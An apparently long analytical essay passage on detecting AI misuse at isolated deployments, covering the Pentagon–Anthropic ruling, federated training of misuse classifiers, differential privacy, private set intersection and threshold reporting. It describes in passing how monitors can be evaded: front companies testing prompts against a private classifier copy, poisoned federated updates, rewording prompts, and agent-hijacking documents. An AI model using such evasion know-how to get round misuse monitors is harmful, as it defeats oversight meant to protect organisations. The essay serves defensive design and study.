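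The appeals court in Washington upheld the other order in September by two votes to one, under a broader law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use old versions forever. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

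The majority's reasoning could also apply to detection rules, because anyone who can send in a rule that blocks requests can change what the system does, even if no data comes out. A customer with the department's views would probably be more willing to accept a monitor that only writes scores to a local log, as Claude Gov's does, than one that can stop the model. An inspector general with the right clearance could then read the log. This would provide some outside oversight without giving the supplier control over operations, but the supplier would learn nothing it could use to protect other customers.

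### Downloadable weights

Downloadable weights remove most of the safeguards in the table, because there is no contract and the user can retrain the model. A developer can publish an improved classifier, but a user who means harm has no reason to install it. An honest organisation can add its own logs and reviews, and these may work as well on its own employees as they would if it used Gemini.

This leads to an argument for selling isolated deployments. If developers refuse to install their best models on site for customers who cannot use a hosted service, those customers will download a model instead, and the developers will lose their remaining safeguards without preventing any misuse. Sambi, who runs Google Distributed Cloud, writes that organisations with strict data rules previously could not use the latest AI and had to build their own systems. In a press release, Cirrascale likewise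 described the alternative as "less capable models they could control".

Both companies sell the remedy, and neither gives figures for how many customers switched. Open models are a real alternative, though. Palantir's air-gapped systems for US agencies run NVIDIA's downloadable models, and Google Distributed Cloud offers open models beside Gemini. But the OpenAI agreement suggests that security-conscious customers do not always leave when a developer refuses. OpenAI would not put its models on edge devices, and the Department of War signed anyway. Few customers have a classified cloud available, however, so a hospital or a small ministry might have decided differently.

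Whether displacement makes misuse worse depends on the customer. Suppose a developer turns away an honest bank, which then downloads a model instead. The bank goes without the encrypted weights that would have stopped a rogue employee from retraining the model, and it may have no supplier to send it new detection rules. In either case, the bank's own staff would do most of the detection, using its own logs. The developer loses some influence because it can no longer make logging a condition of the next update.

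If the developer sells to a front company, the company gets a stronger model that it can use in private, with the model's refusals as almost the only obstacle. If the developer declines to sell, the company can download a weaker model and remove its refusals. Which is worse depends on how much weaker the downloadable model is and how much misuse the stronger model's refusals would have prevented. For routine fraud, the downloaded model may be good enough, in which case declining to sell achieves little. For the most dangerous work, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended networks, the difference in ability could matter a great deal.

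The displacement argument is therefore a good reason to sell isolated deployments to customers the developer has checked carefully, but not to everyone. It becomes stronger as downloadable models catch up, because refusing to sell then withholds less from people who would misuse the model.

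## Training a shared detector without pooling data

A customer that checks only its own logs learns only from its own incidents. If one bank has caught an employee using the model to plan invoice fraud, another bank's classifier may still miss the same scheme because it was never trained on an example. With federated learning, both banks could use a classifier trained on incidents from both, while each bank's prompts stay on its own systems.

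### One round of training

Suppose a developer ships the same misuse classifier with every copy of its model. The classifier's weights are a large set of numbers that determine how much each feature of a request adds to the suspicion score. The developer acts as coordinator and sends every site the current weights. Each site then trains its copy on requests that its staff have confirmed as misuse or harmless, and sends the updated weights back.

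The coordinator averages what it receives and gives more influence to sites with more examples:

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k stands for the weights from site k, n_k for the number of examples at that site, and n for the total number of examples. Suppose that, for one weight, a bank with 600 examples arrives at 0.2, a hospital with 300 at 0.5 and a ministry with 100 at 0.8. The new shared value is 0.35. The coordinator does the same for every other weight and sends out the result, and then the next round begins.

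This procedure, called federated averaging, comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The number of rounds needed depends heavily on how similar the sites' data is. In one test on handwritten digits, a classifier reached 97% accuracy after 34 rounds when all sites had a similar mix of digits, but needed 497 rounds with the same settings when each site had examples of only two digits.

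### Trials with banks

Most of the evidence on federated misuse detection comes from payment fraud, and nearly all of it uses artificial data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) simulated five banks, each with 200,000 payments and a different mix of fraud types. Between 0.5 and 0.6% of the payments were fraudulent. The paper scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct; a perfect score is 1. Detectors trained at a single bank averaged 0.643, compared with 0.903 for the federated detector and 0.925 for a detector trained on the pooled data. After federated training, detectors at banks that had mostly seen one type of fraud scored above 0.94 on another type.

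That last result is the most encouraging for isolated AI deployments, because it means one site's experience can protect another where the problem has never occurred. But the test favoured federated learning. Simple rules generated the frauds, all five banks had equal amounts of data, and each single-bank detector faced types of fraud that were rare or absent in its own training data. Real banks' experience of fraud overlaps more, so they would probably gain less. Some of the researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes the software they used.

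Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial with 13 of them. Under the plan described in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024), Swift would send its own anomaly detector to each bank for local training and combine the results on a server inside protected hardware. Swift (2025) reported that the finished model, trained on ten million artificial transactions, was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The announcement gave no detection rates, so the improvement could have been from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. It also gave no false alarm rate. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions but does not appear to have published results from it.

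The most demanding tests of privacy were probably the prize challenges that the British and American governments launched in July 2022. According to UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*, teams proposed designs and then built them. Independent "red teams" then attacked the systems to see whether they could reconstruct sensitive data, and the judges considered the attacks when choosing the winners. The financial crime track used artificial payments that Swift had created with two banks and a data company.

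*Privacy-Preserving Financial Anomaly Detection via Federated Learning & Multi-Party Computation* (Arora, Beams and colleagues, 2023), a winning entry from Visa's research arm, trained a detector for a payment network. The network had the sender, receiver and amount of each transaction, but not the banks' private records of which accounts they had flagged as suspicious or unusual. For each payment, the network calculated two possible updates to the detector, one assuming the receiving account was flagged and one assuming it wasn't. A cryptographic procedure then selected the right update without revealing the flag. Using the flags raised the detector's average precision, measured across all alarm thresholds, from about 0.6 to 0.7.

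This problem differs from detecting AI misuse at isolated sites. As the intermediary, Swift sees all the payments, and the banks only add a detail about each account. When customers run a model on their own machines, nobody has an equivalent central record of prompts. The trials by Roth and colleagues and by Swift's 13 banks are closer matches because each site trained on its own records.

In *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2023), the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit said that some of the techniques were already entering commercial products, while others were not yet practical.

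### Why a shared detector does not link events

Federated learning spreads knowledge of what misuse looks like. It does not show that events at two sites belong to the same actor.

Suppose the insurer, the university and the shipping firm from the earlier example all run the model locally, and federated training has given them an excellent classifier. Each security team may get an alarm, but the organizations and the coordinator exchange only model weights, which don't list who did what, so nobody learns that the three alarms concern one person.

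A better classifier can still partly make up for missing links between accounts. If federated training raised the attackers' average score in the worked example from 1 to 2, each of their accounts would have about a 16% chance of setting off an alarm, up from 2.3%, and the chance that at least one of the 25 teams got an alarm about an attacker would be 99%. However, about 21 of the 25 accounts would still go unnoticed. Only about 3% of all alarms would be about attackers, so a busy team could easily dismiss a real one.

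Money laundering is a test case for patterns that span several sites. Launderers move money through chains and loops of accounts at several banks, and a single transfer rarely looks suspicious. Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, divided an artificial set of banks into 4 to 32 groups and trained detectors across them. When the groups averaged their detectors' weights but ignored payments between groups, the F1 score fell towards zero as the number of groups grew.

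Losavio and colleagues found a remedy that works because both banks record a payment between them, so each already has some information about the other's account. When the detectors used these records, splitting the banks into 32 groups instead of 4 lowered F1 by only 0.008 and 0.028 for two detectors. Prompts are recorded only by the customer whose model receives them, so the insurer's log contains nothing about what the attacker asked the university's model. A federated misuse classifier would therefore resemble the bank detectors that failed without these shared records.

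Swift's trial also handled linking separately from the federated detector, testing another tool that let banks check intelligence about particular suspicious accounts across borders. For AI misuse, customers would likewise need a method such as private set intersection to compare identifiers, alongside a shared classifier.

### Hiding each site's update

The prompts stay on site, but the weights that leave can reveal something about them. If a ministry's training examples included an unusual project name, a skilled attacker might be able to guess the name from the ministry's weight update. The US standards agency NIST concludes from such attacks that federated learning alone does not fully protect privacy. Sites that train a language model often send only a small add-on called an adapter, but *FedShield-LLM* (2025) warns that a malicious server could exploit these smaller updates as well.

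Secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from seeing any one site's update. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one site adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose sites A, B and C want to send 4, 7 and 1. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 30. A sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74, B sends 7 − 50 + 30 = −13, and C sends 1 − 20 − 30 = −49. The coordinator can't learn anything useful from the separate numbers, but they add up to 12, the sum of the original three. For a weighted average, each site multiplies its update by its number of examples before applying the random numbers.

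If C's message never arrives, the masks that A and B share with C remain in the total and make it unusable. *Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) criticises a rival design for this reason. Other versions of secure aggregation let the remaining sites reconstruct the missing masks, but they require more messages. Secure aggregation also offers little protection in a very small group. If A and B cooperate, they can subtract their own updates from the total and recover C's.

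It also does not protect the finished model, which may have memorised some of the training data. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) found that language models trained with federated learning could leak private data. One defence it tested was adding noise during training, but this also made the models perform worse.

### A campaign that touches three sites

Differential privacy puts a number on this kind of protection. Let M be the whole training procedure, including the noise, and let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ only in what one site contributed. M is differentially private at the level of sites if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

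Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. To meet the condition, the coordinator typically caps the size of each site's update and adds random noise to the sum.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one site's data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. Changing the data at three sites is equivalent to changing it one site at a time, so the limits multiply to e^0.3, or about 1.35. For k sites, the limit is e^(kε).

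Suppose the coordinator builds an alarm that checks each newly trained model for signs of a coordinated campaign, and that it goes off by chance 1% of the time when there is no campaign. Because of the guarantee that hides each site, the alarm can go off at most 1.35% of the time when a campaign touches three sites. This limit applies to every calculation that uses only the model, so a more sophisticated alarm would not help. The three sites can still look for the campaign in their own logs, which the limit doesn't cover.

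The table gives the highest possible detection rate for an alarm with 1% false alarms under other settings.

| What the guarantee protects | ε | Size of the campaign | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of a site's data | 0.1 | 3 sites | 1.35% |
| All of a site's data | 0.1 | 25 sites | 12% |
| All of a site's data | 1 | 3 sites | 20% |
| All of a site's data | 2 | 3 sites | 99.8% |
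| One record | 0.1 | 3 records, one at each site | 1.35% |
| One record | 0.1 | 300 records, 100 at each site | Practically 100% |

These are upper limits, and a real alarm could do much worse. They change quickly with ε. At ε = 2, the limit hardly restricts detection, but one site's data could make some results more than seven times as likely, which a defence agency might not accept.

Per-record protection hides whether any particular request was in the training data, but not that a site had a hundred similar requests. A campaign that leaves many records can therefore show up in the model, which is a problem for a bank that wants to keep an attack private. If the attacker sends only one request to each site, per-record protection hides the campaign as well as site-level protection.

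Roth and colleagues protected individual records. After 100 training rounds, their F1 score was 0.920 without added privacy, 0.889 at ε = 50, 0.879 at ε = 10 and 0.791 at ε = 1. They describe the guarantee at ε = 10 as strong, but its formal limit is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which by itself guarantees very little privacy. Only ε = 1 gave a meaningful limit, and it lowered the F1 score by 0.129.

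A developer would also want to retrain the classifier regularly, and each release adds to the total privacy loss. If each weekly release has ε = 0.1, the simplest accounting method, which sums the values, gives a total of ε = 5.2 after a year. The developer would have to add more noise each week or accept a weaker guarantee.

The same trade-off appears outside payment fraud. *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* (2025) used published COVID-19 case counts to train a forecasting model across local health authorities. Very strict privacy settings made the forecasts useless, but moderate settings left them close to forecasts made without privacy protection. *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (2020), one of the few fraud studies to use real card transactions, also found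 that adding noise reduced accuracy, and that hiding the updates cryptographically did not reduce it further.

Noise does the most harm when the thing to be detected is rare. In the prize challenge, Abadi and colleagues protected the banks' account flags by having each bank change some of them at random. They found that even a slightly higher chance of marking an innocent account as suspicious hurt the detector considerably. If 100 of 10,000 accounts are suspicious and the banks reverse 5% of all flags, about 95 suspicious accounts and 495 innocent ones will be marked as suspicious. That level of noise corresponds to an ε of about 2.9. At ε = 0.1, the banks would have to reverse more than 47% of the flags.

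Simple data can withstand the noise better than detailed data. In a separate artificial test, Losavio and colleagues had banks share either a detailed numerical description of each account or a count of its transactions. Even the noise needed for a weak formal privacy guarantee wiped out the benefit of the descriptions. The count kept most of its benefit at ε = 0.1, although that guarantee hid only a single transaction. A federated classifier's update is much more like the detailed description.

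### Missing labels and unlike sites

Federated training needs confirmed examples of misuse, which isolated sites may not have. In the simulation by Roth and colleagues, each bank had about 1,000 labelled frauds. A hospital might confirm two cases of AI misuse in a year, or none. Misuse that nobody noticed is labelled harmless in the training data, so if one site has poor detection, the shared detector learns to miss some of the same misuse at other sites.

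The averaging formula can make this worse because it weights each site by its number of requests. A site with 100,000 ordinary requests and no known incidents has 100 times as much influence as a site with 1,000 requests, even if 20 of them were confirmed misuse. The coordinator could weight sites by their number of incidents instead, but customers would have to disclose that number, which many consider sensitive. It could also add its own examples of misuse to the training data, but these would cover only the types it already knows about.

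Sites also differ in what counts as normal use. A classifier averaged across sites will tend to be too strict with questions about scams from a bank's fraud team and too lenient with the same questions from a warehouse. A site with the necessary staff can fix much of this by training the shared classifier a little further on its own data.

If a type of misuse has an exact sign, such as a distinctive set of instructions, federated learning is probably the wrong tool, because the customer that finds the sign can send it to the others in one message. It is more useful for behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a rule.

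### Dishonest participants

A front company that runs the model locally could join the training too. It might label its own fraud as harmless, or skip the training and send whatever weights it liked.

One dishonest site can cancel out the changes that all the others send. Suppose ten sites count equally, and nine honest ones each send a change of +1 to the detector's weight for some sign of fraud. If the tenth sends −9, the average change is zero. If the coordinator limits every change to between −1 and 1, the dishonest site can only reduce the average to 0.8. The coordinator also needs to limit or check the number of examples that each site reports, because the standard formula weights sites by that number, and a site that claims a million examples could outweigh all the others.

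A cap does not stop a site from gradually weakening the classifier for one kind of request by sending plausible updates. The coordinator could look for such attacks by inspecting each update, but secure aggregation prevents that. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) tested defences that inspect the adapter each participant sends during federated training of language models, with 30% of participants malicious. On one safety measure, its best version scored 52.7% higher than Multi-Krum, an established defence. Customers who insist that nobody sees their updates could not use the *Safe-FedLLM* defence in this form.

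Researchers are developing ways to check participants' updates without revealing them. NIST mentions the systems FLTrust and EIFFeL, but notes that much of this work had not yet reached practical software libraries. Roth and colleagues assumed that all participants were honest and did not test poisoning. Contracts may be enough to keep a group of well-known banks honest, but a developer with hundreds of lightly checked customers can't rely on them.

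Every participant also receives the finished classifier, so a front company could test prompts on a private copy until it found wording that passed. The same wording might then work at every other site.

### Detectors for language models

Very few published studies have tested federated learning for detecting the misuse of language models. The most direct test is *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (Jayathilaka, 2025), which used 509 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to make a model ignore its instructions or produce harmful text. Jayathilaka converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, divided 407 of the prompts among three simulated sites, and trained a simple classifier over ten rounds. The classifier correctly labeled all of the other 102 prompts.

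The same classifier did equally well when trained on the pooled data, which suggests that the test was too easy to reveal a difference. Jayathilaka did not report how well each site would have done alone, so we can't tell from the experiment whether federated training helped at all. The system had neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy. The paper also describes one site's data as evenly balanced in one passage and 90% malicious in another.

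Other work concerns training the language models themselves rather than misuse detectors. *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (2025) found that harmful data from participants significantly degraded the shared model's safety. A developer that wants customers' help with detection would therefore do better to train a separate classifier with them and leave the main model alone, because the model could still refuse harmful requests if the classifier failed.

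Nobody seems to have published a trial of a federated misuse classifier on real prompts from several organisations. Such a trial would have to compare the federated classifier with each customer's own classifier and with the developer's latest one, since sending out a better classifier every month is much simpler than federated training. If the developer's hosted service already provides plenty of examples, federated training may add little. It can help more with kinds of misuse that occur mainly at isolated customers, such as fraud by bank employees.

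### Carrying rounds across an air gap

A connected on-premises site could complete a training round in minutes or hours. At an air-gapped site, somebody would have to carry the current weights in on a drive and carry the site's update out.

If the courier comes every 30 days and can wait while the site trains, a round takes 30 days. If the courier has to collect the update on the next visit, a round takes 60 days, because the coordinator cannot prepare the next version until it has the update. The table applies these times to the number of rounds in each experiment above.

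| Rounds | Example | 30 days per round | 60 days per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Simulated banks, when performance had stabilised | 5 months | 10 months |
| 10 | Jayathilaka's prompt classifier | 10 months | 20 months |
| 34 | Digit test with similar sites | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 497 | Digit test with very different sites | 41 years | 82 years |

Five rounds might be tolerable for slow-changing misuse such as fraud by employees. But each round takes as long as the slowest site, and with simple secure aggregation, one missing drive would make the whole round unusable. The sites could reduce the number of trips by training for longer between exchanges, but if their data is very different, their models may then diverge too much for the average to be useful.

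The main obstacle is probably getting the weights out of the site, rather than time. A data diode that lets updates in blocks outgoing data, so the weights have to leave on a drive that a security officer approves, and the officer can't tell by reading millions of numbers whether they contain a secret. A very small classifier is easier to approve. Jayathilaka's has 385 weights, including one constant. If the site rounds each weight to one of 256 values, the update is 385 bytes, so even a malicious program could smuggle out no more than a short paragraph per round.

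A more practical arrangement would leave sealed sites out of the training rounds, much as Kaspersky's isolated customers receive updates without contributing data. Connected customers would train the classifier together, and sealed sites would get the finished version with their regular updates. Anything the sealed sites reported would be a written description, which a security officer could at least read before releasing it.

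## Matching and counting warning signs without revealing them

To learn that one attacker caused their three alarms, the insurer, the university and the shipping firm must compare data they each hold, such as network addresses or the text of instructions. Few organisations would send a list of these to one another or to the model's developer. An obvious compromise is to send hashes, which are values that a standard formula computes from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, so two sites can see which items they share.

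Hashing doesn't hide anything that others can guess. Someone who receives the hash of a network address can hash every possible address until one matches. The older address format, still in wide use, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which a computer calculating a billion hashes per second would get through in under five seconds. Staff of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned in 2024 that hashing does not make personal data anonymous. The agency had accused the online counselling service BetterHelp of sending Facebook hashed email addresses while knowing that Facebook would reverse the hashes. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements.

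The safety identifiers that OpenAI asks customers to attach to requests have the same weakness if a customer makes them by simply hashing email addresses. Mixing a secret key into every hash would stop outsiders from guessing, but every participating site would need the key, and a front company among them could then test guesses against the other sites' lists. Plain hashes are good enough only for items too long and random to guess, such as most API keys.

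### Comparing two lists with secret exponents

Private set intersection lets two parties find out which items they have in common without revealing the rest. One common version uses repeated exponentiation. Suppose a bank and a hospital have both recorded an indicator encoded as 4. They calculate modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The bank's secret exponent is 3 and the hospital's is 5.

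The bank computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, and sends 18 to the hospital. The hospital raises 18 to the fifth power, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 3. The hospital also computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 12, and sends 12 to the bank. The bank cubes 12 and also gets a remainder of 3. The order makes no difference because both results are the remainder of 4¹⁵. The two sites compare the results and see a match.

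The hospital has a second indicator, encoded as 9, that the bank does not have. It sends 9⁵, which leaves 8, and the bank cubes 8 and gets 6. Nothing on the bank's list ends at 6, so there is no match, and the bank cannot work back from 8 to 9 without the hospital's exponent. To test a guess, the bank would have to ask the hospital to apply that exponent, and the hospital can limit how many items it processes.

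With numbers this small, the bank could find the exponent by trying every possibility. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long or points on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent in those systems with ordinary computers. *Assessing Disease Exposure Risk with Location Data* (2020) proposed the large-prime version so that phones could check whether their owners had been near infected people without disclosing the owners' locations.

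A real system also has to hash each item before applying the exponents, because exponents alone preserve relationships between items. For example, the bank knows that the hospital's version of 4 is 12, so without hashing it can square 12 to get 6, the hospital's version of 16, without asking the hospital. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system that hashes items onto an elliptic curve and uses a new hash function for each run.

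The encryption doesn't stop a participant from lying about its list. A dishonest hospital could fill its list with addresses it is curious about and learn which ones the bank has seen. Contracts, limits on list size and checks on where items came from can reduce this problem.

### Four billion stolen passwords

Compromised-password checking shows that private matching can work at a large scale. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google browser extension that compared people's logins with more than 4 billion stolen usernames and passwords, without revealing the logins to Google or the rest of the list to users.

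The browser first puts the username and password through a deliberately slow hash that needs 256 megabytes of memory, which makes it hard to test millions of guesses. It then applies its secret exponent and sends the result along with the first two bytes of the hash. Google's server uses those two bytes to select one of the 65,536 parts of its list, and returns only that part, with Google's own exponent applied. The browser finishes the comparison, and Google never receives the outcome.

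Sending two bytes unencrypted reveals a little information, though Thomas and colleagues estimated that each login would share those bytes with at least 357,000 others. Sending them reduces the download for each login from the whole list, which had 3.4 billion entries after duplicates were removed, to about 1.5 megabytes.

Nearly 670,000 people installed the extension during four weeks in early 2019. It checked over 21 million logins and found that 1.5% used stolen credentials, and 26% of the warnings led to a new password. It matched the username and password together, so it didn't warn people just because a stranger had used the same password. In a manual test on 50 popular websites, it failed to recognise the login form on 4 of the 44 that had one, so it would miss logins on those sites.

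A developer could offer a similar service for credentials that attackers have stolen from AI customers. A customer would learn that it needed to replace a password without revealing its passwords to the developer. But checking against a list finds only entries already on it, so the service would not help three sites discover an attacker whom nobody had yet identified.

### Revealing an indicator only when three sites report it

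In threshold reporting, every site sends its encrypted indicators to one collection point, where an indicator becomes readable only if at least k sites have submitted it. This lets sites look for unknown attackers without comparing their lists in pairs, which would require 19,900 comparisons for 200 customers.

The sealing relies on a method called secret sharing. For k = 3, it hides a secret number in the equation of a parabola and gives each site one point on the curve. For example, the equation could be 7 + 2x + 5x², again modulo 23, where 7 is the secret. Three sites might hold the points (1, 14), (2, 8) and (4, 3), which together determine the equation and reveal the 7. Any two of these points fit 23 different parabolas, one for each possible secret, so two sites learn nothing about the secret.

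The difficulty is getting sites that have never communicated to use the same parabola. Davidson, Genereux and colleagues (2021) solved this in *STAR* for software companies that want usage statistics without identifying individual users, and reported that large-scale deployments already used their code.

Suppose the insurer, the university, the shipping firm, a bank and a ministry each run the model on their own connected machines and use STAR with k = 3. An intruder has used the same long set of instructions at the first three.

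1. Each site disguises the instructions and sends them to a "randomness server". The server applies a secret key and returns the result without being able to read the text. Sites that send the same text end up with the same result.
2. From that result, each site derives an encryption key, a parabola that hides the number behind the key, and a tag. It encrypts the instructions, perhaps with a note giving the date and a contact address.
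3. Each site sends the encrypted text, one point on the parabola and the tag to a second server, the aggregator.
4. The aggregator groups reports by tag. It finds three with the same tag, recovers the key and reads the instructions and the notes.

If the bank and the ministry both report another indicator that nobody else has seen, the aggregator has only two points and cannot read it, but it can detect that the two tags match. A match reveals little among a million anonymous browsers, but among five named organisations it might reveal that a bank and a ministry have the same problem. Davidson and colleagues suggest sending reports through a proxy that removes the sender's identity. A site could still put its name in the encrypted note, which would become readable only when the indicator does.

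The two servers must not cooperate, so the developer might run one and an independent auditor the other. A dishonest aggregator can still guess to a limited extent, by asking the randomness server about likely indicators and looking for their tags. STAR makes this harder by changing the randomness server's secret key before sites submit their reports. Fake participants can also test guesses. If two of the five sites are dishonest, both can submit the same guess, and if it opens, they learn that another site had it too.

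STAR processed a million reports in about 20 seconds, so computing power is not an obstacle. Prio, an older family of protocols, handles only numbers, according to Davidson and colleagues. It could show that malware alerts had doubled across the five sites, but not that three sites had found the same script.

What sites submit matters more than which protocol they use. If sites report only what their own staff find suspicious, and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing the intruder, all three affected sites will report only 12.5% of the time. Lowering k from 3 to 2 raises the chance of a match to 50% but exposes more innocent matches. Sites could instead submit every item of a certain kind, suspicious or not, and use the threshold to reveal only those that enough sites share.

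Canadian universities and research institutions already match and count network addresses to detect attacks. Their internet provider, CANARIE, flags any outside address that contacts at least three institutions within a set period. In earlier research, this rule caught 95% of attacks on several institutions. Institutions currently send CANARIE their logs in readable form. In *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum tested a way to apply the rule while hiding every address below the three-institution threshold.

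The test used a week of real logs from 54 institutions. On average, 33 took part in each hourly comparison, the largest list held about 144,000 addresses, and the calculation took 170 seconds. The slowest calculation took just over seven minutes. Unlike STAR, this protocol has no tags, so the collector cannot see which sites share an item below the threshold and has to try every combination of three institutions. There are 5,456 such combinations for 33 institutions, compared with ten for five sites.

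This is the closest precedent for linking activity at isolated AI sites, because it can find an attacker whom no single institution suspected. But the 95% figure doesn't measure false alarms, and a retailer's shopping assistant would receive far more innocent traffic from shared VPN addresses than a university's internal machines do.

### What sites could compare

The published trials used passwords, network addresses and photographs, all of which have a fairly obvious form to compare. The possible warning signs of AI misuse are more mixed.

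| Possible indicator | Can others guess it? | How an attacker avoids a match | Use inside an air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address or account name | Often | Registers a different one at each site | Little, since staff accounts rarely exist elsewhere |
| Network address | Yes | Uses different proxies | Almost none |
| Stolen credential | Passwords often, API keys rarely | Uses each one at a single site | Only for credentials that also work elsewhere |
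| Malware file or code fragment | Rarely | Makes small changes to the code | Good, if the file came from outside |
| Recurring instruction or prompt | Short ones, yes | Rewords it | Good, if the text came from outside |

Many of the traits that link hosted accounts, such as payment cards and VPN connections, do not exist behind an air gap. Internal network addresses do, but they come from ranges that thousands of organisations reuse, so finding 10.0.0.5 in the records of two sites does not indicate a link between them.

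Files and texts are more promising because an attack that can reach several sealed sites at once, such as a tampered update or a document that hijacks AI agents, would leave the same item at each site. A match at three sites would be hard to dismiss as a local fault.

Sealed sites would need a protocol with few exchanges. Arpaci and colleagues describe one in which each site sends a single message, but all sites must share a key and keep it from the collector. A courier could bring in the key with an update and carry out the message on a drive. As with federated training, the security officer would have to review a file of random-looking numbers. The officer might solve this by approving the readable list of indicators and then recreating the file from it on a separate machine, but this would work only if the software recorded its random choices.

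Matching would still be slow. Arpaci and colleagues cite a security company's analysis in which 75% of attacks spread to a second institution within a day. With a monthly courier, matching would mainly help investigators find past victims.

### When the wording changes

Changing one letter of a prompt changes its whole hash, so exact matching works only if the attacker reuses text without editing it. Sites can ignore capital letters and spacing, or split each prompt into overlapping eight-word fragments and compare those. If an attacker changes every tenth word, two fragments survive between one change and the next. But common phrases would also match, and an attacker can use a language model to rewrite the whole text for each site.

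Similarity matching compares meaning instead. Two prompts match if the lists of numbers that represent their meanings are close enough. Doing this privately, known as fuzzy private set intersection, is much harder than exact matching. If two sites each had 10,000 prompts, comparing every pair would take 100 million comparisons, and if one in a million pairs matched by chance, there would be about 100 false matches.

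*Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents protocols that ran up to 145 times faster than earlier ones. For items described by a few numbers, the work required still includes a factor of 2^d, where d is how many numbers describe each item. That factor is a manageable 4 for a location on a map, which takes two numbers, but more than 10¹¹⁵ for the small prompt classifier in the previous section, which used 384 numbers per prompt.

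Hao and colleagues avoid that factor in another protocol, which they tested with up to 64 numbers per item. It requires the items on each list to be well separated in every number. If each number lies between −1 and 1 and a match allows a difference of 0.01, only about 100 items can fit on a list without overlapping. Real prompts would break this rule almost immediately, because ordinary requests resemble one another. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) says the field is at an early stage, with overhead that hinders practical use.

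Similarity matching already works well for one kind of content, known images of child sexual abuse. Online services detect these with perceptual hashes, fingerprints that change little when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains that organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain compile the lists of known images. Services compare uploads with the fingerprints, so they do not need to keep the images themselves, and keeping them would be illegal in many countries.

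Perceptual hashing suits these images because people circulate copies of the same picture. It finds only pictures close to those on the list, and people who know how it works can alter an image enough to evade it. A reworded prompt is more like a new photograph of the same scene, which a perceptual hash is not designed to recognise.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple proposed combining perceptual hashes, private matching and a threshold. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, an iPhone would compare it with an encrypted list of known abuse images. Neither the phone nor Apple could read the result for a single photo. Apple could open low-resolution copies of the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches, and its staff would check them before reporting anyone. Apple's system would count matches within one account, whereas STAR counts reports from different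 participants.

Apple (2021) reported 3 false matches in a test of 100 million ordinary photos and none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. It chose the threshold by assuming a much higher error rate of one in a million, and aimed for less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging any given account. The arithmetic is sound if errors are independent, because at the assumed rate even a library of five million photos would have far less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the threshold of 30 false matches.

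The weakest assumption is that false matches are independent of each other. Someone who takes 40 nearly identical pictures may get 40 false matches or none. The research group Open Privacy objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million test photos showed, and that the fingerprinting might work differently on different kinds of image. The pornography test was also too small to support the assumed error rate for that type of picture, because zero errors in 500,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about six in a million.

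The larger dispute was about what else such a system could search for. Abelson and colleagues argued that scanning on people's own devices is mass surveillance, even if it starts with material everyone agrees is illegal. Antivirus software also scans a device, but it does so to protect the owner. Only a policy decision would keep governments from expanding the list to include lawful material they disliked, and a software update could extend the search from photos to text. Owners could not check the list because it consisted of encrypted fingerprints.

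Apple had tried to answer this in its design. A fingerprint would go on the list only if child safety organisations under at least two governments had submitted it independently. Every iPhone in the world would carry the same list, and Apple would publish a value that let owners and auditors confirm this. Apple's reviewers would reject any match that was not child abuse material, such as a political cartoon.

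These measures protect against one government secretly adding an image. They are weaker against two governments that cooperate, or against a law that openly orders Apple to search for something new. Cryptographic proof of which list a phone uses doesn't prevent governments from demanding a different list later.

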